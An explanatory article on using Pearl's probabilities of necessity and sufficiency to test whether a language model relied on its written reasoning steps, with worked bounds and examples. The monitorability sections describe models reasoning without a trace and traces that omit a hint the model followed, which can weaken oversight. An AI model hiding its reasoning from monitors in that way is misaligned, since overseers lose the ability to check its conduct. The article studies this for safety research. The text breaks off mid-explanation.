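# Probability of necessity and sufficiency as a measure of whether a model relied on its stated reasoning

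## What does it mean for a language model to rely on a step it wrote?

The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) measures causation as the chance that an outcome would occur if a possible cause were present and would not occur if it were absent. The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out its mathematics in 1999, together with two related quantities, the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS). The obvious users were epidemiologists and lawyers, who have to ask whether a particular exposure made a particular person ill. Researchers have since applied PNS to language models, which commonly write out some reasoning before they answer. That reasoning may have produced the answer, or the model might have given the same answer with different text in its place.

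### Two routes to an answer

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each point, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Because the draws are random, two runs on the same question can produce different outputs. The reasoning a model writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought, or trace. A step is one unit of the trace, usually a sentence or a line of calculation.

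A language model relies on a step it wrote if its answer causally depends on that step. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for every later token, so the step can influence the answer. But the question is still in the input too, so the model can instead work out the answer from the question internally, without writing out that work. The reader sees a derivation and a matching answer in both cases, so seeing the step before the answer doesn't show that the model relied on it.

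There is some reason to expect a model to rely on the steps it writes. Users once had to ask a model to think step by step. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that newer reasoning models are trained to write a trace before they answer, and that this training favours traces that help the model reach a high-reward answer. This argument applies to traces in general and doesn't establish whether a particular sentence in a trace mattered to the answer.

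### Editing a step

To find out, an experimenter changes the step and looks at what happens to the answer. The edit tests now in use go back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, who treated each sentence as a step. One of their questions concerns an invented people, the Huhulians. 30% of them own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. What share of all Huhulians have at least four? The model's trace ran, in substance:

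1. 30% own at least one TV.
2. Of those, 24% own at least four.
3. 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, which is 7.2%.
4. So the answer is (D), 7.2%.

A second model edited step 2, replacing 24% with 20%, and the first model then rewrote the rest of the trace from that point. It calculated 20% of 30% as 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose (C), 4.67%. (Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%.) The answer changed when the step changed, which is evidence that the model was not ignoring its trace.

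In a second test, early answering (or early-exit answering), the experimenter cuts the trace after some step and asks for the result. If the model already gives (D) as reliably after step 2 as after step 4, then writing out steps 3 and 4 did not help it reach that answer. A third test replaces the whole trace with rows of dots to see whether the extra computing time alone helps. A fourth rewords the trace to see whether the exact phrasing carries hidden information.

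Lanham and colleagues ran these tests on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The trace changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Without a trace, the model could already answer 82% to 96% of the science questions but only 28% of the algebra problems, which suggests that it relied on the trace when it could not answer without one. One set of logic questions complicates this explanation, because it showed the second-highest dependence on the trace even though having a trace raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%. A model can therefore rely on a step without benefiting from it, since the step can lead to a wrong answer as well as a right one.

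### The average effect

Statisticians have a standard notation for what such an edit measures. Let X = 1 when the trace contains the original step, and X = 0 when the step has been deleted or replaced with a corrupted version, a paraphrase or a newly sampled step. Let Y = 1 when the model gives the reference answer, which is normally its answer in the original run, whether or not that answer was correct. Each run has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the original step and Y(0) with the edit, and an experimenter observes only one of them.

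What the experimenter can do is carry out many runs of each kind and compare the rates:

S1 = P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1), context)

S0 = P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0), context)

Average effect (ATE) = S1 − S0

The "do" is Pearl's notation for setting a variable by intervention rather than observing its value. The distinction matters even for text. Suppose someone compares traces that the model wrote on its own, some with the 24% step and others with a 20% step. The traces with the wrong figure may come from runs that misread the question from the first line, and the misreading by itself would lower the rate of correct answers. Under do(X = 0), the experimenter inserts the 20% sentence regardless of what the model would have written there, and leaves the earlier text unchanged.

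Suppose that in the Huhulian example, the model answers (D) in 90 of 100 runs with step 2 intact and in 30 of 100 runs with the 20% version, where it can rewrite steps 3 and 4 after the edit. Then S1 is 0.9, S0 is 0.3 and the average effect is 0.6. If the experimenter instead corrupts step 2 but keeps the original steps 3 and 4, which contain "7.2%" and "(D)", the model will probably still answer (D). S0 might then be 0.85, and the average effect of the same edit would be 0.05. Both figures are correct, but they measure the effect of step 2 in different contexts, where the context is the other steps that the experimenter holds fixed. A statement about how much a step matters therefore needs to specify both the context and the replacement. Several published scores, including the True-Thinking Score, combine average effects from more than one context.

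If the experimenter holds the whole trace fixed, they can read the model's probability for each option directly instead of sampling answers. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures reliance this way, as the probability of the model's original answer given its trace minus the probability of the same answer given the edited trace. This has the form of S1 − S0. The paper mostly reports the drop on a logarithmic scale, because plain differences understate reliance when the model starts out unsure. An answer that starts at a probability of 0.4 can lose at most 0.4, even if it depended entirely on the trace.

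When the experimenter has to estimate probabilities by counting runs, the estimates are noisy. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, a release from OpenAI, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compute the same kind of difference for changes to a model's prompt, with 30 runs in each arm. At rates near one half, the standard error of a difference between two groups of 30 is about 0.13, so an observed effect of 0.2 is compatible with no effect. Selecting the largest effects also tends to overestimate them, because they are large partly by chance. To avoid this, the researchers use 60% of the runs to decide which cases show an effect and the remaining 40% to estimate its size. Anyone who tests forty steps of a trace and reports the three with the largest effects needs a similar precaution.

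An average can also hide effects that cancel out, even with more runs. Suppose a step makes the model reach the reference answer in 20% of runs and prevents it from doing so in another 20%. S1 and S0 are then equal and the average effect is zero, even though the step decided the result in 40% of runs. Averaging over questions can similarly hide whether a model relies on its reasoning for more answers or relies on it more heavily for each one. Resck and colleagues gave four small open models the same questions in eight languages and corrupted one word of each trace. On questions that mainly test knowledge, the corruption changed 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, a language in which the models have seen far less text. The models relied on their reasoning for more answers in Yoruba, but not more heavily for each one.

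### Reliance, faithfulness and monitorability

Much of the literature calls these edit tests measures of faithfulness, but faithfulness is broader than what they test. A trace is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. Reliance is narrower, and either can occur without the other.

A model may depend heavily on a trace that leaves out something important. If the prompt contains a hint that a professor favours (B), the hint may steer the model towards an argument for (B) that never mentions the professor. Corrupting the argument would change the answer, so the model does rely on it, but the trace is unfaithful because it omits the hint that led to the argument. A model may also settle the answer internally and then write down accurately how it got there. Editing that trace would not change the answer, even though the trace is faithful. Lanham and colleagues allow for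 both cases and offer their tests only as a way to rule out particular kinds of failure.

Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can predict or detect a property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating on a task, so it depends on the reader as well as the text. Guan and colleagues argued in April 2026 that a trace can be perfectly monitorable without being completely faithful. Their example is a model doing long multiplication that uses 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. The trace is not fully faithful because it omits part of the computation, but a monitor that can fill in 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it. They conclude that full faithfulness is too strict a requirement for a safety tool, and add that it is hard or even impossible to measure.

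The example is sound, but it assumes the monitor knows what the model left out. That is a safe assumption for the times table, but much less safe for a motive or a hint the model followed without mentioning it, and those omissions matter most to someone looking for misconduct. It is less safe still when the monitor is a weaker model than the one it watches. Even so, the complaint about measurement is a good reason to study reliance separately. Nobody has a full, readable record of what produced an answer, so a trace can't be checked against one for faithfulness, but anyone with access to the model can test reliance by editing a step and running it again.

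### Why a score is wanted

People use traces to oversee models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that one advanced model usually reviews another's actions and the reasoning text used to plan them. In almost every setting that OpenAI studied in 2025, monitors that read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. But reading a plan helps little if the model's behaviour does not depend on it.

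Researchers from several AI companies and institutes warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this advantage might be fragile. Evidence from late 2026 supports this warning. AISI tests models before their release, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". One of AISI's tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026). The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

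This looks like a by-product of ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models with lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, reason better without a trace. Some architecture changes also improve reasoning without a trace. A forum post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. Lowering perplexity is much of the purpose of the first stage of training, so developers can hardly avoid the effect by choosing not to lower it. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent, but it calls its two proxies for monitorability imperfect. These proxies are the ability to reason without a trace and the ability to control what a trace contains.

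Tests without a trace are imperfect because a model that can solve a problem without writing anything may still use what it writes, just as someone who can multiply 24 by 3 in their head may still copy the product from the line above. These tests show whether the model could have answered without a trace, but an overseer reading a particular trace wants to know whether the model used it. The average effect does not fully answer that either. If a model can repair the Huhulian calculation from the question whenever someone corrupts step 2, S0 will be nearly as high as S1 and the average effect will be close to zero, even if the model took the 24% directly from the step it had written in the original run.

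## What do PN, PS and PNS measure, and when can they be calculated?

The average effect compares two separate groups of runs. Pearl's probabilities of causation concern what would have happened in the same run with and without the step. This makes them closer to what an overseer wants to know about a particular trace, but harder to calculate. Nobody can observe both outcomes of one run, so the data usually narrow each probability only to a range.

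### Four response types

A run includes everything that determines its outcome apart from the step: the question, the text before the step, and the random draws the sampler makes afterwards. Each run then has one definite outcome with the step and one with the replacement, which gives four possible combinations.

| Response type | Outcome with the step, Y(1) | Outcome with the replacement, Y(0) |
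|---|---|---|
| Always right | reference answer | reference answer |
| Helped | reference answer | another answer |
| Harmed | another answer | reference answer |
| Never right | another answer | another answer |

"Right" means only that the model gives the reference answer, which may itself be wrong. Mueller (2021), in *Estimating Individualized Causes of Effects by Leveraging Population Data*, sorts patients into the same four groups and uses them to take the average effect apart. With the original step, the model gives the reference answer in the always-right and helped runs. With the replacement, it does so in the always-right and harmed runs. So:

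S1 = always-right share + helped share

S0 = always-right share + harmed share

S1 − S0 = helped share − harmed share

The always-right runs cancel out, and the helped and harmed runs offset each other, as in the earlier case where a step decided the outcome in 40% of runs but had no average effect.

### Definitions

PNS is the helped share:

PNS = P(Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0)

It follows from the subtraction above that PNS equals the average effect plus the harmed share.

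PN and PS each look at a narrower set of runs. Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation* (1999), defined them by conditioning on what actually happened:

PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

PS = P(Y(1) = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

Runs in which the model wrote the step and gave the reference answer are either helped or always right, and PN is the fraction of these runs that are helped. Runs that lacked the step and missed the reference answer are either helped or never right, and PS is the fraction of these that are helped.

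PN and PS can differ a great deal for the same cause. In Pearl's example, the oxygen in a room that caught fire has a high PN, because the fire would not have started without it, but a low PS, because oxygen rarely starts fires. A fatal shot from 1,000 metres also has a high PN and a low PS, since the victim would be alive without it but such shots usually miss. According to Tian and Pearl's *Probabilities of causation* (2000), PS is high when there is an active process by which the cause can produce the effect, and PN is high when no other process would have produced it anyway. A model that can rework a calculation from the question has another way to reach the answer, so a step in that calculation may have a high PS and a low PN.

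An overseer with a finished trace already knows that the step and the answer both occurred, so PN is the natural quantity to use. PS matters more to someone who wants to repair failed runs by inserting a step.

A simple identity ties the three together. Write x for "the step occurred", x′ for "the replacement occurred", y for "the model gave the reference answer" and y′ for "it gave another answer". Then:

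PNS = P(x, y) × PN + P(x′, y′) × PS

This holds because every helped run falls into one of two groups, depending on whether the step occurred. A helped run with the step must have produced the reference answer, so it is one of the runs counted in P(x, y), and PN is the fraction of those runs that were helped. A helped run without the step must have missed the reference answer, so it is one of the runs counted in P(x′, y′), and PS is the fraction of those that were helped.

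Suppose the model writes the step in half its runs, S1 is 0.6, S0 is 0.5, and 30% of runs are helped runs, both among those with the step and among those without it. Then 30% of runs contain both the step and the answer, and 50% of those are helped runs. Another 25% contain neither, and 60% of those are helped runs. The identity gives 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3, which matches the assumed 30%.

### Why an experiment leaves a range

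The 30% in that example was an assumption, and no experiment on separate runs could have measured it. If a run with the step ends in the reference answer, it may be helped or always right. If a run without the step ends in another answer, it may be helped or never right. More runs give more precise estimates of S1 and S0, but we still can't tell which type any run belongs to.

In *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019) give an example in which the same trial results are consistent with a PN of 1 or 0.5. A trial finds that a medicine raises the share of healthy schoolchildren from one third to two thirds. Ann took it and is healthy, and PN is the probability that she would not have been healthy without it. If the medicine helps two thirds of children and harms the other third, every healthy child who took it owes their health to it, so PN is 1. If it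 helps one third and does nothing for anyone else, half the healthy children who took it would have been healthy anyway, so PN is 0.5.

Some statisticians have objected that a joint probability of two outcomes is meaningless if nobody could observe them together. Tian and Pearl reply that a causal model defines both outcomes as functions of the same background conditions, so a probability distribution over those conditions fixes the joint probability. PNS therefore has a definite value within any given model. But at least two models fit the data in Ann's case, and this argument doesn't help choose between them.

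### Bounds under exogeneity

Pearl named two obstacles to calculating these quantities. The first is confounding, where a hidden factor influences both the cause and the effect. The second is that, even without confounding, S1 and S0 do not determine how the outcome with the step and the outcome with the replacement pair up within each run. Exogeneity rules out confounding. It holds if runs in which the step happened to occur give the reference answer at the rate S1 (P(y | x) = S1), and runs in which the replacement happened to occur give it at the rate S0 (P(y | x′) = S0).

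The pairing is still unknown, but arithmetic limits it. Let A be the always-right share. Since S1 = A + PNS, we have PNS = S1 − A, and the only question is how large A can be. Always-right runs count towards both S1 and S0, so A cannot exceed the smaller of them. If S1 and S0 add up to more than 1, the two sets of successes must also overlap by at least S1 + S0 − 1. Subtracting the largest and smallest possible A from S1 gives:

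max(0, S1 − S0) ≤ PNS ≤ min(S1, 1 − S0)

PN is the helped fraction of the runs that succeeded with the step, and PS is the helped fraction of the runs that failed without it. Under exogeneity the bounds for PN therefore come from dividing by S1, and those for PS from dividing by 1 − S0:

max(0, S1 − S0) / S1 ≤ PN ≤ min(S1, 1 − S0) / S1

max(0, S1 − S0) / (1 − S0) ≤ PS ≤ min(S1, 1 − S0) / (1 − S0)

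(The division assumes that helped runs are as common among runs with the step as among runs without it, which is slightly stronger than exogeneity as defined above. Tian and Pearl found that the weaker condition yields the same bounds.)

Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, credit the bound on PN to the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland, who published it in 1989, and the bounds on PS and PNS to Pearl. They point out that these are Fréchet bounds, the standard limits on how often two events can coincide when only their separate probabilities are known. The unknown here is the coupling, or how the outcomes with and without the step vary together across runs.

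Take a step with S1 = 0.6 and S0 = 0.5. The two extreme couplings look like this:

| | No harmed runs | As many harmed runs as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Helped (PNS) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Harmed | 0 | 0.4 |
| Never right | 0.4 | 0 |
| PN | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| PS | 0.2 | 1 |

Both columns add up to the same S1 and S0, so no number of further runs could distinguish them. Of the reference answers given with the step, the share that would have disappeared without it could be anywhere from one in six to five in six. An overseer therefore learns very little about whether the model relied on the step.

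The range for PNS isn't always this wide. When the average effect is positive, its width is the smaller of S0 and 1 − S1, so it is narrow if the model almost never reaches the answer without the step, or almost always reaches it with the step. For the misquoted 24% in the Huhulian problem, the illustrative rates were S1 = 0.9 and S0 = 0.3 when the model could rewrite the later steps. PNS then lies between 0.6 and 0.7, and PN between 0.67 and 0.78. With the later steps held fixed, S0 rose to 0.85, so PNS lies between 0.05 and 0.15 and PN between 0.06 and 0.17, but PS could still be anything from 0.33 to 1. As with the average effect, a low PN when the later steps are held fixed doesn't rule out that the model used the 24% it had written.

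The range narrows to a single value when S0 is 0 or S1 is 1. If S0 is 0, the model never reaches the answer without the step, so PN is exactly 1. If S1 is 1, PN is exactly 1 − S0. If an experimenter always takes the model's most probable token instead of sampling, both rates are 0 or 1, and two runs, one with the step and one without, are enough to identify the response type for that way of generating text only.

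A step with no average effect can still have a wide range of possible PNS values. Mueller describes a trial in which 40% of patients recover with the treatment and 40% recover without it. PNS could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.4.

### Monotonicity

The upper ends of these ranges all need harmed runs. Monotonicity is the assumption that there are none, in other words that the step never prevents an answer that its replacement would have allowed. Epidemiologists call it "no prevention", as when they assume that no smoker was saved from lung cancer by smoking. With the harmed share at zero, every quantity collapses to its lower end:

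PNS = S1 − S0

PN = (S1 − S0) / S1

PS = (S1 − S0) / (1 − S0)

In the example these are 0.1, 0.17 and 0.2. Epidemiologists call the formula for PN the excess risk ratio and often report it as the share of cases "attributable" to an exposure. The ratio exceeds one half when S1 is more than double S0, which is why courts have treated a doubled risk as evidence that an exposure probably caused an illness. Tian and Pearl complained that people who use such formulas seldom state the assumptions behind them. Given exogeneity alone, the excess risk ratio is only the lowest value PN could have. Anyone who reports the average effect of a step as its PNS is therefore either giving a conservative estimate or assuming monotonicity without saying so.

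Data can refute the monotonicity assumption but cannot establish it. Monotonicity requires S1 ≥ P(y) ≥ S0, where P(y) is the overall rate of the reference answer when the model runs without intervention. Under exogeneity, P(y) is an average of S1 and S0, so the test reduces to whether S1 is at least S0. The example passes, with S1 = 0.6 and S0 = 0.5, but up to 40% of its runs may still be harmed.

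Monotonicity is not guaranteed for a step in a language model's reasoning. A correct intermediate result may lead the model into a longer derivation where it makes a mistake, even though it would have started again from the question and succeeded if that step had been left blank.

### Adding observational data

When exogeneity fails, a second source of data becomes useful. Experimental data come from setting X, and supply S1 and S0. Observational data come from recording which value of X occurs on its own and what follows. Tian and Pearl combined the two and assumed neither exogeneity nor monotonicity:

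PNS ≥ max(0, S1 − S0, P(y) − S0, S1 − P(y))

PNS ≤ min(S1, 1 − S0, P(x, y) + P(x′, y′), S1 − S0 + P(x, y′) + P(x′, y))

PN ≥ max(0, (P(y) − S0) / P(x, y))

PN ≤ min(1, (1 − S0 − P(x′, y′)) / P(x, y))

PS ≥ max(0, (S1 − P(y)) / P(x′, y′))

PS ≤ min(1, (S1 − P(x, y)) / P(x′, y′))

The lower bound on PN shows where the extra information comes from. S0 is the share of the whole population that would have the outcome without the cause. The observational data identify some of these people, those who had the outcome without the cause, and their share is P(x′, y). The rest, S0 − P(x′, y), must be people who had the cause. In the worst case, all of them also had the outcome. Subtracting their share from P(x, y) leaves P(y) − S0, the smallest possible share of people who had both the cause and the outcome but would not have had the outcome without the cause. Dividing by P(x, y) gives the bound.

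Tian and Pearl apply this to an invented lawsuit over the death of the plaintiff's relative, who chose to take a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it. Among patients who choose for themselves, half take the drug, and 2 in 1,000 of those die, against 28 in 1,000 of those who avoid it. P(x′, y), the share of all these patients who avoid the drug and die, is 0.014, which equals S0. Everyone who would die without the drug is therefore among those who avoided it, so none of the patients who chose the drug would have died without it. PN is 1, which means the drug killed the plaintiff's relative. The manufacturer points to the trial, where the excess risk ratio is only 0.125, and a court relying on the trial alone would have taken that as the probability that the drug caused the death.

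Tian and Pearl chose these numbers to make the point, and few real data sets would close the gap completely. Narrowing it can still change a decision. *Causes of Effects* (Mueller, Li and Pearl, 2022) gives a hypothetical example of a scarce vaccine that raises survival from 37% to 57% among older people and from 45% to 55% among younger people. The average effect favours giving it to older people first. According to the trial data, the share who would survive only if vaccinated is between 20% and 57% of older people and between 10% and 55% of younger people, so either group could have the larger share. With suitable observational data, the ranges narrow to 20% to 40% for older people and 40% to 55% for younger people, which favours vaccinating younger people first.

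### What "sharp" means

Tian and Pearl call their bounds sharp, meaning that nobody can improve them without stronger assumptions. Xie and Li, in *On the Tightness of Bounds for Probabilities of Causation*, call such bounds tight and define the term formally. Bounds are tight if, for every possible combination of experimental and observational data, one causal model fits the data and puts the quantity at the lower bound, and another fits the data and puts it at the upper bound.

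If the bounds are sharp, an experimenter can narrow a range of 0.17 to 0.83 only by adding assumptions or collecting a different kind of data. A better derivation might narrow it if the bounds are loose.

Tian and Pearl showed that the bounds are sharp by treating the problem as a linear programme. X, Y(1) and Y(0) each take two values, so a model is described by eight unknown probabilities. The data impose linear constraints on these probabilities, and PNS is the sum of two of them. A computer program by Alexander Balke found the highest and lowest values symbolically. Xie and Li do not consider this a formal constructive proof, and they supply one for PNS. For the lower bound, they divide all possible data into four cases according to whether P(y) lies above or below S1 and S0, and in each case they give eight probabilities that attain the bound. Their construction is easier to check, but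 the original result does not seem to have been in doubt, because the optimum of a linear programme is attained by some set of probabilities that satisfies the constraints, and any such set corresponds to a causal model.

Causes and outcomes with more than two values were harder to bound. They arise with traces because an experimenter may compare several replacements and a multiple-choice question has several answers. For example, one might ask how likely it is that the same run would end in (D) with the original 24% and in (C) with 20%. Balke's method needs nⁿ × n unknowns for variables with n values, which is 1,024 for four values and 100 billion for ten. In *Identification of Probabilities of Causation*, Shu, Wang and Li (2025) gave explicit formulas for the bounds and proved them valid for any number of values, but verified that they were sharp only in low dimensions. In October 2026,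 Shu and Li proved them sharp in every dimension in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*.

### Exogeneity in a trace

The result in the lawsuit arose because patients chose the drug for reasons connected to their prognosis. With a model, by contrast, everything computed before a step is written is a function of the preceding text, so an experimenter with the full text can hold all of it fixed. The sampler then picks the step using random draws that are independent of its later draws. Once the preceding text is fixed, the step and the answer therefore share no hidden cause, so exogeneity holds by construction and Pearl's first obstacle is removed.

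The same fact makes observational data useless for narrowing the bounds. Shu and Li note that observational data add nothing if treatment is assigned independently of how individuals would respond, as in a randomised trial. Let p be the probability that the model writes the step. Then P(y) is p × S1 + (1 − p) × S0, which lies between S1 and S0, so neither P(y) − S0 nor S1 − P(y) can exceed S1 − S0 when that difference is positive. The two extra terms in the upper bound become weighted averages of S1 and 1 − S0, so they can't be below the smaller of the two. For the step with S1 = 0.6 and S0 = 0.5, the bounds on PNS would still be 0.1 and 0.5 after recording a million natural traces from the same starting text.

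Natural traces can substitute for experimental ones if the model writes both the step and the replacement often enough to estimate the two rates. If the model would hardly ever write a corrupted sentence, the experimenter still has to insert it. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines the PN of a reasoning step through this kind of intervention, where the experimenter replaces the step and the model writes the later steps again. This definition fits the regenerated context used for the Huhulian problem above.

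Exogeneity depends on fixing the full preceding text, and it is easy to lose. Pooling natural traces that began differently reintroduces confounding from the misread question, which affects both the step and the answer. A hidden system prompt has the same effect, as does a provider showing users a summary instead of the actual trace. Exogeneity is also lost if a developer generates ten traces and keeps the one with the best answer, because the answer then partly determines which steps appear in the trace.

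For mild violations, Watson and Beckers propose a weaker condition, that no hidden factor shifts the probability of the cause by more than some amount δ. They derive sharp bounds that widen as δ grows. In a test built on data from a trial of a job-search programme, the correct δ of about 0.0125 gave ranges roughly 40% narrower than those with no assumption. But if an analyst sets δ too low, the range may exclude the true value, and the data can rule out only some of the wrong choices.

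### Splitting runs by context

Observational data can't narrow the bounds for a step, but more detailed experimental data sometimes can. Suppose that S1 = 0.6 and S0 = 0.5 came from runs in which the model's earlier text set the problem out in percentages half the time and in fractions the other half. The experimenter inserted the step and its replacement equally often in each half, and now analyzes the two halves separately.

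| Earlier text | S1 | S0 | Helped share (PNS) | Harmed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Fractions | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Both, pooled before bounding | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Both, bounded and then averaged | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

The width of the range for PNS shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1. PNS could equal the pooled lower bound of 0.1 only if the step harmed no runs. After fractions, however, the replacement does better by 0.2, so the step must harm at least a fifth of those runs. PNS could equal the pooled upper bound of 0.5 only if every run that failed with the replacement succeeded with the step. But after percentages, 90% of runs fail with the replacement and only 50% succeed with the step, so at least 40% fail with both. Pooling allowed failures after percentages to be matched with successes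 after fractions, even though no single run can have both kinds of earlier text.

In general, with z standing for the kind of earlier text:

PNS ≥ Σ P(z) × max(0, S1(z) − S0(z))

PNS ≤ Σ P(z) × min(S1(z), 1 − S0(z))

Mueller proves that splitting the data into groups never widens the bounds. It doesn't narrow them either if the effect has the same sign in every group and the same term sets the upper limit in each. Splitting therefore helps most when a step's effect differs between groups, which is also when a single average describes it worst. In the example, splitting also shows that monotonicity fails, although the pooled rates were consistent with it.

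Bounding PNS separately for each subgroup can narrow its range considerably. Mueller and colleagues describe 700 patients who chose whether to take a drug. Of those who took it, 68% recovered, against 54% of those who did not, but men were more likely both to take the drug and to recover. Within each sex, patients who took the drug recovered less often than those who did not. Using sex only to correct the average effect leaves PNS anywhere between 0 and 0.297. Bounding men and women separately lowers the upper limit to about 0.015, which the paper rounds to 0.01, so at most about 1.5% of patients would recover with the drug but not without it.

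With small groups, random error may cause some of the narrowing. The lower bound replaces every negative difference with zero and keeps every positive one, so random errors no longer cancel. If a step has no effect on the answer and the model is correct half the time, groups with 30 runs in each arm will produce an average lower bound of about 0.05 instead of 0. Adding more groups of that size doesn't reduce this error, but it makes the result look more precise than it is.

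The groups must also depend only on text that comes before the step. Later steps may change when the step changes, so a group defined by them would contain different runs in the two arms. Some methods do use such intermediate events, but their assumptions suit traces poorly. Dawid and colleagues analyse chains in which each event depends only on the one before. If all the links behave alike, even an unlimited number of favourable intermediate observations raises the lower bound on Ann's PN only from 0.5 to 0.58, and the upper bound stays at 1. Chains whose links differ can narrow the range much more. But a trace is not a chain in this sense, because a language model writing its answer can draw on the question and on every earlier step. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) gives a way to combine several incomplete sources, such as one table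 of results by topic and another by length, with no table for the two together. That could reduce the number of runs needed when there are too few to fill every combination.

An overseer with one particular trace can't narrow the range by splitting on earlier text, because they already know that text and don't want an average over groups. In another example from Mueller and colleagues, splitting a population by ancestry narrows PNS to between 0.275 and 0.5 for someone whose ancestry is unknown, but PNS is between 0.55 and 0.75 for someone known to have a particular one of the two ancestries. The overseer should likewise use only runs that start from the text they know. If those runs give 0.6 and 0.5, the range for PNS stays at 0.1 to 0.5.

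Such runs differ only in the sampler's random draws. Mueller and colleagues use a coin toss to show how much this kind of randomness can matter. Let X = 1 mean betting a dollar on heads, X = 0 betting it on tails, and Y = 1 winning. Both bets win half the time, so the average effect is zero and PNS could be anything from 0 to 0.5. Someone who records the coin finds that a bet on heads wins whenever the coin lands heads and a bet on tails wins whenever it lands tails, so PNS is exactly 0.5. In a trace, the random draws after the step play the coin's role. An experimenter can record those too, but which outcomes they pair together depends on how the sampler turns random numbers into words.

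## Does it matter whether a model's sampling is treated as hidden noise or as chance?

PNS compares two outcomes of the same run, but "the same run" is ambiguous when a model samples its answer. The question and the text before the step stay fixed, but the sampler could either reuse the random draws that determine the later words or make new ones. This choice can more than double a step's PNS without changing S1 or S0.

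### Three readings of "the same run"

On Pearl's classical reading, every run contains hidden noise that settles both outcomes in advance, and the probabilities only reflect our ignorance of that noise. For a step with S1 = 0.7 and S0 = 0.5, we can then infer only that PNS is between 0.2 and 0.5.

Another reading treats sampling as pure chance, so nothing determines the next word until the sampler draws it from the model's probabilities. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) argues that this is how people intend a language model to work. On this reading, we can find out what the model might have written after a different prompt by running it on that prompt. The original output carries no information about the new one, because every later word depends on all the text before it, including the part that changed. The same argument applies to a reasoning step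 if we treat everything up to and including that step as the prompt.

The outcomes with the step and with the replacement are then independent. Success with the step tells us nothing about the replacement, so PN is just the replacement's overall failure rate. The same reasoning gives PS and PNS:

PN = 1 − S0

PS = S1

PNS = S1 × (1 − S0)

Watson and Beckers give these formulas for models with no hidden variables. In the example, the formulas give single values rather than ranges, with PN at 0.5, PS at 0.7 and PNS at 0.35. Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, also get single values by assuming independence. They consider the assumption appropriate when we can observe all the direct causes of an outcome, but not when a hidden variable affects the outcome under both settings of the cause.

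A sampler's random numbers can be that kind of hidden variable. Computers normally calculate random-looking numbers from a starting value called a seed rather than using true chance, and an experimenter who controls the sampler can save those numbers and reuse them after editing a step. On this third reading, "the same run" includes the same random numbers, and the experimenter can observe both outcomes. Suppose the answer is yes or no, "yes" is the reference answer, and the sampler says "yes" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below the probability of "yes". Numbers below 0.5 give "yes" with or without the step, and numbers above 0.7 never do. Numbers between 0.5 and 0.7 give "yes" only with the step, so PNS is 0.2.

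| | Shared random number | Independent draws | Highest possible PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| Helped (PNS) | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Harmed | 0 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Never right | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 |
| PN | 0.29 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| PS | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |

The shared number produces no harmed runs, so it gives the same result as assuming monotonicity.

Independence is sometimes clearly the right assumption. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) cites a Russian roulette example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, in which someone must spin and fire either a six-chamber gun or a seven-chamber gun, each holding one bullet. If the six-chamber gun kills them, the chance that they would have survived with the other gun is 6/7, because one gun's spin has nothing to do with the other's. Assuming monotonicity would give only 1/7. Two runs of a language model may resemble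 two separate spins or may use the same random numbers, depending on how the sampler is set up.

### Same probabilities, different PNS

Sharing random numbers still doesn't give a unique answer when there are more than two possible words. Samplers can turn random numbers into words in different ways, and one popular choice for counterfactuals is the Gumbel-max method. A model gives every token a score, and tokens with higher scores are more probable. The method adds a separate random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

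token at position t = the w with the highest score(w) + noise(t, w)

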